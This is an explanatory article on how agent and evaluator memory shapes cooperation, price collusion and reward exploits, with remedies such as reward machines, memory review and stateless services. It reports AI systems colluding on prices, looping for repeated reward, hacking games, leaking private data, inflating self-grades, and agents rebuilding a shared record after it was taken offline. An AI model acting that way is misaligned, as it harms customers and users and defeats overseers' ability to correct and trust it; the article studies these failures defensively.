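*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) counts the outcomes in a two-step game. Agent A can first give up 0.1 points to give agent B 1 point. B can then give A 9 points without losing any itself. B also receives 10 points in one of two equally likely states, whatever either agent does.

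Deterministic Markov policies allow three equilibrium outcomes. In all three, A never pays and B averages 5 points, while A averages 0, 4.5 or 9 depending on the states in which B gives. If B remembers whether A paid, it can choose to give only when A has paid. This adds two outcomes, in which A averages 4.4 or 8.9 and B averages 6. B's threat to withhold the 9 points works even though the agents know which step is last, because B loses no points by carrying it out.

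### Payments that depend on the past

Memory can also help a principal, someone who pays an agent to work. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) study a principal who sees the results of an agent's work but not its actions in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*. They prove that payments that depend on history can earn the principal strictly more than any Markov scheme, in which payments depend only on the current state and time step.

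Their example amounts to two jobs, such as surveying a site and then building on it. The survey is worth 1 to the principal and costs the agent 0.25. A successful building is worth 2. Careful building costs the agent 0.5 and always succeeds, while careless building costs 0.125 and succeeds half the time. To make careful building worthwhile for the agent, the principal has to pay 0.75 for success. The agent then gains 0.25 on average either way, and Bollini and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal recommends.

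| | Markov payments | Payments that depend on history |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the survey | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pay for the building | 0.75 | 0.75, but only if the agent did the survey |
| Principal's total gain | 2 | 2.25 |
| Agent's total gain | 0.25 | 0 |

With history-dependent payments, the agent does the survey for free to avoid losing the 0.25 it gains from building. The agent does the same work under both schemes, so the principal's extra profit comes entirely out of the agent's profit.

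The principal must commit to the scheme in advance. Otherwise the agent would have little reason to believe the threat, since the principal would still gain 1.25 by paying for the building even if the agent skipped the survey. Bollini and colleagues prove that the principal needs to track only one number rather than the whole history. This number, the "promise", is how much the agent can still expect to gain by following the recommendations.

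### Cooperation as a goal and as an exploit

Whether a designer wants agents to cooperate depends on who is harmed. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two warehouse robots, and defecting means blocking a shared corridor. Their owner wants them to cooperate, and memory helps them do so.

Suppose the two agents are pricing programs in an online marketplace. Cooperating means charging a high price, and defecting means undercutting the other seller. Each program's proxy objective is its own profit, while the marketplace's owner wants low prices for customers. Without memory, the programs have only one equilibrium, in which both charge low prices and earn 1 point per round. With one bit of memory each, they can sustain high prices and earn 3 points per round, which raises both proxy scores but makes customers pay more.

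High prices maintained this way may please a seller who cares only about profit, but they are an exploit if the seller told the program to maximize profit and meant it to compete fairly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, which programs that never communicate don't make.

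### Pricing programs with one period of memory

Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers that set prices by Q-learning. Each seller's program chose from 15 prices and received only the two prices from the previous period as input. The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0, the competitive level in a single round, to 1, the level that a monopolist controlling both sellers would earn.

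Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs reached average profits of 0.70 to 0.90 on this scale. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level. They learned this by trial and error, without being told to do it, typically over hundreds of thousands of periods.

The researchers also removed the programs' memory, which few studies of exploits have done. Profits were then only slightly above the level of about 0.12 that the coarse grid of prices alone could explain. Profits also fell, to 0.16, when the researchers made the programs short-sighted by lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35. In these simulations, high profits therefore depended on both memory and concern for later rewards.

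High prices alone don't prove that sellers punish each other. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study of firms that chose how much to produce, in which memoryless, short-sighted programs restricted output even more than programs with memory. They suspect that the memoryless programs had failed to learn the best strategy. Bichler and colleagues also found that two sellers using UCB, an algorithm that favors options it has tried less often, kept prices near the maximum while learning only from their own profits.

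Programs can also punish sellers that did nothing wrong. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues report that the programs started price wars after drops in demand as well as after real price cuts.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and its own notes. The researchers told the agents to maximize long-run profit and did not mention colluding or punishing price cuts.

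Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers tested. One prompt repeated the importance of profit and led to near-monopoly profits. The other mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales and led to lower prices and profits. In a later version of the paper, the results also held for GPT-5.2.

The agents' prices were consistent with punishing a rival for cutting its price. When the rival's price had been 1 unit lower in the previous period, an agent's own price was lower by about 0.10 under the profit-focused prompt and 0.02 under the other. Fish and colleagues tested whether trying to avoid a price war affected prices by replacing the agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding one. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Replacing the notes with a plan to undercut the rival lowered prices by about as much, so the rise didn't come merely from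 erasing the old notes.

Bichler and colleagues varied what language-model sellers could remember. They measured prices on a scale from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the level that maximizes the sellers' joint profit.

| What each seller received | Price level |
|---|---|
| Full record of recent periods, including the rival's prices | About 1 |
| A shorter record of the same kind | No lower |
| Summaries instead of the full record | About half as high |
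| Full record without the rival's prices | About half as high |
| Summaries without the rival's prices, with a new pricing plan only every 50 periods | 0.13 |

What the sellers remembered therefore mattered more than how far back their records went, though the sizes of the effects are uncertain because each condition had only five runs and individual runs varied widely. The finding fits the results of Calvano and colleagues, whose programs needed only the previous period's prices to punish a price cut.

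Hiding the rival's prices doesn't always restore competition. In one run, a seller with a full record kept returning to a high price, and a rival that couldn't see that price learned from its own sales that it could charge more too. Prices averaged 0.26 late in the run, compared with a competitive level of at most about 0.13 and a maximum of 0.36.

### When remembering more than the opponent brings no advantage

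Punishment is useful only if other agents adapt to it. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player gains nothing from a longer memory against an opponent with a fixed strategy and a short memory. Wang summarizes this result as "Shortest-Memory Player Sets the Rules of the Game" in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, a set of slides on their paper.

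The proof relies on averaging, much like the occupancy theorem's. If the opponent's move depends only on the last round, a short-memory player can copy how often the long-memory player cooperates after each possible result of that round, averaged over everything that might have come earlier. The opponent can't react to anything earlier, so each result leads to the next with the same average frequency as it did with the long-memory player, and both players' long-run scores stay the same.

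For example, suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. A player who repeatedly cooperates three times and then defects once has to count rounds. The results go through this cycle:

| Player | Opponent | Player's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
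| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |

Both players average 2.75 points. After mutual cooperation, the player cooperates half the time and defects the other half. After any other result in the cycle, it cooperates. A player who remembers only the last round can follow these rules by tossing a coin after mutual cooperation, and both players again average 2.75 points.

The result doesn't make memory useless, because the replacement player still remembers one round. That is even enough to take advantage of an opponent. Press and Dyson found strategies, based only on the last round, that force a fixed relationship between the two players' scores. Under the standard payoffs, a player can use these probabilities of cooperating:

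- 11/13 after mutual cooperation;
- 1/2 after cooperating while the opponent defected;
- 7/26 after defecting while the opponent cooperated;
- 0 after mutual defection.

The player's average score is then three times as far above 1 as the opponent's, whatever strategy the opponent uses. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the player averages 3.73 points and the opponent averages 1.91.

A longer memory can still help if the opponent learns during the game or if the player doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces. If the player doesn't know, the opponent's type is a hidden part of the state, and earlier rounds are evidence about it. *The Art of War* cites a finding that Press-Dyson strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations but can be effective if players can identify their opponents and adjust to them.

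### Longer histories and less cooperation

More memory can also make cooperation harder to sustain. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play four games in which cooperation benefits the group but each player has an incentive to act selfishly. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from 0 to 80.

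Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with a history of two rounds and 21% with a history of 80. Some of the other declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 38% to 35% in a trust game. In the remaining 10 combinations, cooperation stayed high.

Having no history usually reduced cooperation too. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 3% of the time without any history and 100% of the time once it saw a single round. The theory of punishment would predict this, since agents without memory can't respond to past behavior. The folk theorem allows for the later decline, because lasting mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but it doesn't predict it.

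Cooperation may have declined with longer histories because short ones force agents to forgive. An agent that sees two rounds loses sight of a defection after two rounds, while an agent that sees 80 keeps reading about it for 80. To test whether the history's content or its length was responsible, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in view but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the length of the history didn't prevent cooperation by itself.

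Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds of history cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision, and 7% when it reasoned first. After Mistral-7B was trained on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in one of the games, its cooperation rate when given 80 rounds of history rose to at least 96% in all four games.

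The study used fairly small, open models well behind the current frontier, and its results don't carry over to every setting. The GPT-4 sellers kept prices high when they could see 100 periods of history, and shortening the record did not lower prices in experiments by Bichler and colleagues. A longer history may therefore break up cooperation that a designer wants but leave intact the cooperation between sellers that harms customers.

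## Whether to limit the agent's memory or extend the evaluator's

A designer who finds an exploit can extend the evaluator's memory or limit the agent's. If the evaluator has a record of what it has already rewarded, it can avoid rewarding the same thing again. Removing the agent's memory prevents it from carrying out exploits that depend on what happened earlier.

### A checkpoint that pays every time

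Suppose a robot has 100 steps to reach a finish line worth 10 points. It starts three steps from a fork and passes a checkpoint on the way there, which earns 1 point each time. From the fork, one road reaches the finish in three steps, and the other loops back through the checkpoint to the fork, also in three steps. A robot that heads straight for the finish earns 11 points. One that always takes the loop passes the checkpoint 33 times and earns 33 points without finishing.

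The robot can loop without memory, because it makes the same choice every time it reaches the fork. Taking memory away could make the outcome worse. A robot that counts its steps can loop until time has almost run out and then finish with 42 points, but the best plan for a robot with no memory and no clock is to loop forever.

The evaluator can remove the exploit by storing one bit that records whether it has already awarded points for the checkpoint. Looping then earns 1 point, and finishing still earns 11. The robot doesn't need to see the bit, because heading for the finish is best whether or not the bit is set.

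A badly designed bit can create a new exploit. Suppose a third road leads from the fork through a pit stop and back in three steps, and the designer resets the bit at the pit stop so that a repaired robot can earn the checkpoint again.

| Checkpoint rule | Always loop | Finish at once | Alternate between pit stop and checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays every time | 33 | 11 | 17 |
| Pays once | 1 | 11 | 1 |
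| Pays once, but the pit stop resets it | 1 | 11 | 17 |

A robot that always makes the same choice at the fork gains nothing from the reset. Choosing roads at random helps a little, raising the average to at most about 12.8 points. A robot that remembers which loop it took last can alternate between the two loops and earn 17 points without finishing. Resetting the bit only at the start of a run would remove this exploit.

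### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a standard way to write such records down. A reward machine is a small automaton with a finite number of nodes, each standing for something that has happened so far. A labeling function L turns each new state s′ into an event, such as "checkpoint" or "finish". The event and the current node u determine the reward and the next node:

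reward = r(u, L(s′)), next node = δ(u, L(s′)).

The corrected checkpoint needs two nodes, "unpaid" and "paid". In "unpaid", the event "checkpoint" gives 1 point and moves the machine to "paid", where the same event gives nothing. The event "finish" gives 10 points from either node. The faulty version has an extra arrow, labeled "pit stop", from "paid" back to "unpaid". A designer can look for this kind of mistake before training by checking for cycles of arrows whose rewards add up to more than zero, since any such cycle might let an agent collect points repeatedly.

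The reward depends only on the state and the node, so an agent that sees both can learn with ordinary methods. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method learns a separate policy for each part of the machine and is guaranteed to find the best overall policy when the states are few enough to list in a table.

Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, according to *Reward Machines* (2022), a later paper by the same group. But a machine has finitely many nodes, so it can count only up to a fixed number. Ordinary machines also give a fixed reward for each transition. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to give random rewards, for tasks such as mining, where the reward varies with the purity of the ore and the market price.

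### Learning the record from examples

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) point out in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* that writing a reward machine by hand is laborious and that mistakes can lead to unintended behavior. Their method infers the machine from an expert's behavior, without any record of rewards, events or nodes. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. A solver then searches for a machine and a labeling function that satisfy these constraints.

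Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to |S| · u² steps are long enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is the largest number of nodes the machine could have. With ten states and two nodes, that is 40 steps. However, the method assumes the expert does the task in the best way, so if it learned from the looping robot, it would infer a reward that makes looping the best behavior.

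Other recent methods relax different requirements. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from written task descriptions and connects them to images. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) uses probabilities for events and nodes instead of treating them as certain, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses noise. If an evaluator detects events unreliably, its record will be unreliable too, and an agent could earn points by triggering false detections.

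A record can also be a set of numbers instead of an automaton. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, trained neural networks on runs labeled only with their total scores. The best network learned a rule for updating a hidden record of two numbers, and a reward that depends on the state, the action and that record. The comparison network had no record and scored each step separately. The table shows the average squared error of both networks' predicted scores on three of the five tasks.

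| Task | What the score depends on | Error without a record | Error with a learned record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Whether half the time has passed | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Key | Whether the agent has collected a key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | How long the agent has charged | 7.8 | 0.1 |

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and let them see the learned record. These agents performed nearly as well as agents with the true rewards and the true record, and did better on two tasks. Agents with the true rewards but no record did poorly. Extending the evaluator's memory may therefore require extending the agent's too, because the right action can depend on the record. In the Key task, an agent that can't tell whether it has the key doesn't know where to go next.

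The labels came from programmed scoring rules, not from people. Early and colleagues note that a person's hidden record may include moods and biases as well as facts about the task. A network that learned those biases accurately would reward an agent for exploiting them.

### Clearing or shortening the agent's history

The simplest way to limit an agent's memory is to clear its context between tasks. The agent then can't carry an exploit forward in its context, but it can still find one within a task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, language models also hacked in single games, where they had no earlier games to remember. In most settings, they hacked more often as the games got harder. Forbidding hacking in the prompt reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

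No experiment described so far measures how much clearing the context alone reduces exploits. The closest evidence concerns other safety failures. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied office assistants that leaked private information or made unauthorized commitments. In one case, an assistant had stored two employees' severance payments as a range of £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000.

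Researchers first ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron in the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated over time both with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive. To separate the effect of memory, the researchers saved copies of the agent's memory at different points and tested the agent on the same requests with each copy. With more history in memory, the agent committed more violations that it avoided without memory. The order in which it had encountered the material mattered little.

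This measure counts violations that memory caused but not those it prevented, so it doesn't give memory's net effect. It also doesn't show that the agent has to start every task with an empty memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues trained a monitor that checks what the agent has retrieved and predicts a violation before the agent answers. It caught 97% of violations on new requests in one setting and 98% in another. A designer could then remove the suspicious items or have the agent answer that one request without memory.

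Shortening an agent's history is a milder limit, but a summary can lose safety instructions as well as the information an exploit needs. In the pricing experiments, sellers with summaries charged less than sellers with full records, but hiding the rival's prices from a full record worked about as well. Removing only the information an exploit needs can therefore be as effective as shortening the whole history, and it leaves the agent more information to use.

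### Correcting what the agent stores

An agent can also keep its memory while something else checks the contents. *MemEvoBench* compares several options on questions, with misleading entries deliberately mixed into the memory. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in the first round.

| Model | No memory | Misleading memory | With a safety prompt | With correction tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
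| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 85.2% | 72.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6% | 84.2% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 67.0% | 46.0% | 19.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the correction tools than with no memory. But those tools let it search the web as well as rewrite memory entries, and the agents without memory had no web search, so some of the improvement may come from looking up answers.

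In a second set of tasks, the danger also came from what software tools returned, such as private details in a search result. Removing memory made almost no difference in these tasks. For Qwen3-32B, the unsafe rate was 77.1% with memory and 78.3% without it, and for Qwen3-Next-80B the two rates were swapped. Clearing the memory can't help much when the cause of the unsafe behavior is in the agent's current input.

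Whoever reviews a memory must also not be prone to the same mistakes as the agent that wrote it. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had language models answer factual questions, grade their own answers, and store the answers with the grades. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, and GPT-5.4 marked 41% of its own. An agent that trusts these grades will reuse the wrong answers it marked as correct.

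Suppose a correction moves each stored grade a fraction α of the way toward a reviewer's grade, and the reviewer repeats a fraction β of the original bias. The remaining bias is 1 − α(1 − β) times the original, plus any new errors the reviewer introduces. If α is one half, an independent reviewer (β = 0) halves the bias, and a reviewer with the same bias (β = 1) removes none of it.

The experiments fit this formula. On the Claude memories, the correlation between stored grades and actual correctness started at 0.22. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32, and a reviewer that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. Combining several GPT-5.4 models didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Pruning memories at random lowered the correlation, so a smaller store isn't necessarily better.

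Correcting the grades also slightly improved honest work. On a benchmark of database queries, agents answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory and 54.0% with memories they had graded themselves. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when a check that didn't use the correct answers lowered suspicious grades.

Filtering by task reward is riskier because it can fill the memory with shortcuts and discard the only record of a safety rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the agent can't recover a discarded rule unless someone supplies it again. The agent may also misuse a sound memory, so *Memory, Know Your PLACE* (2026) controls both what the agent stores and which entries may influence a given answer. The combination performed better than either control alone.

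Shao and colleagues found that warning agents to treat memories only as references helped, but fell far short of solving the problem. Training can make a model more resistant to a slanted record. In self-training experiments by Shi and colleagues, feedback from a separate model more than doubled the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B resisted the shortcut, while a fixed safety prompt raised it by only about 10 percentage points. Adding the feedback to self-training had little effect on ability, with the average coding score falling from 65.5 to 64.6 and the average math score rising from 44.7 to 44.9.

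### The argument for stateless services

A stateless agent starts every task from the same condition and keeps nothing afterward. Its main advantage is that tests stay relevant, because the agent has the same memory when it serves its thousandth customer as when the designer tested it. It also can't use its own notes from one task to prepare for the next, which prevents the exploit in which the delivery robot was careful only on its first trip.

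Stateless agents are easier to govern, too. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists five properties that a persistent agent should preserve, including that deletions take full effect and that operators can trace and undo changes. An agent that resets has all five automatically because it has no lasting memory. For agents that keep memory, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for explicit controls on writing, retention, retrieval and deletion.

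The main objection to limiting an agent's memory is that many tasks need it. A tutor has to know what a student found difficult last week, and a software agent may need to know which repairs have already failed. When part of the state is hidden, forgetting can also make a shortcut more attractive than honest work, as in the backup task. Without memory, the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested would have lost its substantial gain on software repairs.

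Clearing the agent's context also may not make the whole system stateless, because files, shared servers and model weights can carry information forward. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI took one shared record offline, and agents started another within days. A designer who wants a stateless service therefore has to reset the environment along with the agent and block channels between agents.

A compromise is to clear the agent's memory only between unrelated tasks, or to give each customer a separate memory. The tutor could then remember a student without carrying that student's details, or a trick that pleased that student, into lessons with someone else.

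### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of the exploit | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|
| The score pays repeatedly for something that should count once | A record for the evaluator |
| The agent can tell which steps or episodes the evaluator checks | Unpredictable checks, or removing the information that tells them apart |
| Training gives credit for setting up later rewards | Short-sighted training with an overseer's approval, as in MONA |
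| Stored experience favors a shortcut | Independent review of the store, or a reset |
| Earlier drafts mislead the judge | A fresh judge for each draft |

Evaluators should generally remember more, but earlier drafts are an exception. In the essay experiment, a judge that saw only one draft gave scores closer to human readers' scores than a judge that had followed the whole exchange. A record helps if it contains the facts that the score should depend on, such as whether the agent has already received the reward for a checkpoint, but an argument between writer and judge can distort the score.

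Unpredictable checks can prevent gaming without changing the agent's or the evaluator's memory. In the example with two rooms, the inspector always checked the first room, so a robot with one bit of memory cleaned that room and skipped the other. If the inspector instead picks a room at random after the robot has finished, each room cleaned adds half a point on average, minus 0.3 points for energy. The expected score is 0.4 for cleaning both rooms, 0.2 for cleaning one, and 0 for cleaning neither, so the robot does best by cleaning both, however much it remembers.

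This works only if the average reward for cleaning a room, at the lower rate of checking, is at least as large as the penalty for the effort. If the penalty were 0.6 points per room, the robot would lose 0.1 points on average for each room it cleaned and would do better to clean neither. The owner would then have to check both rooms or raise the reward for a clean room above 1.2 points.
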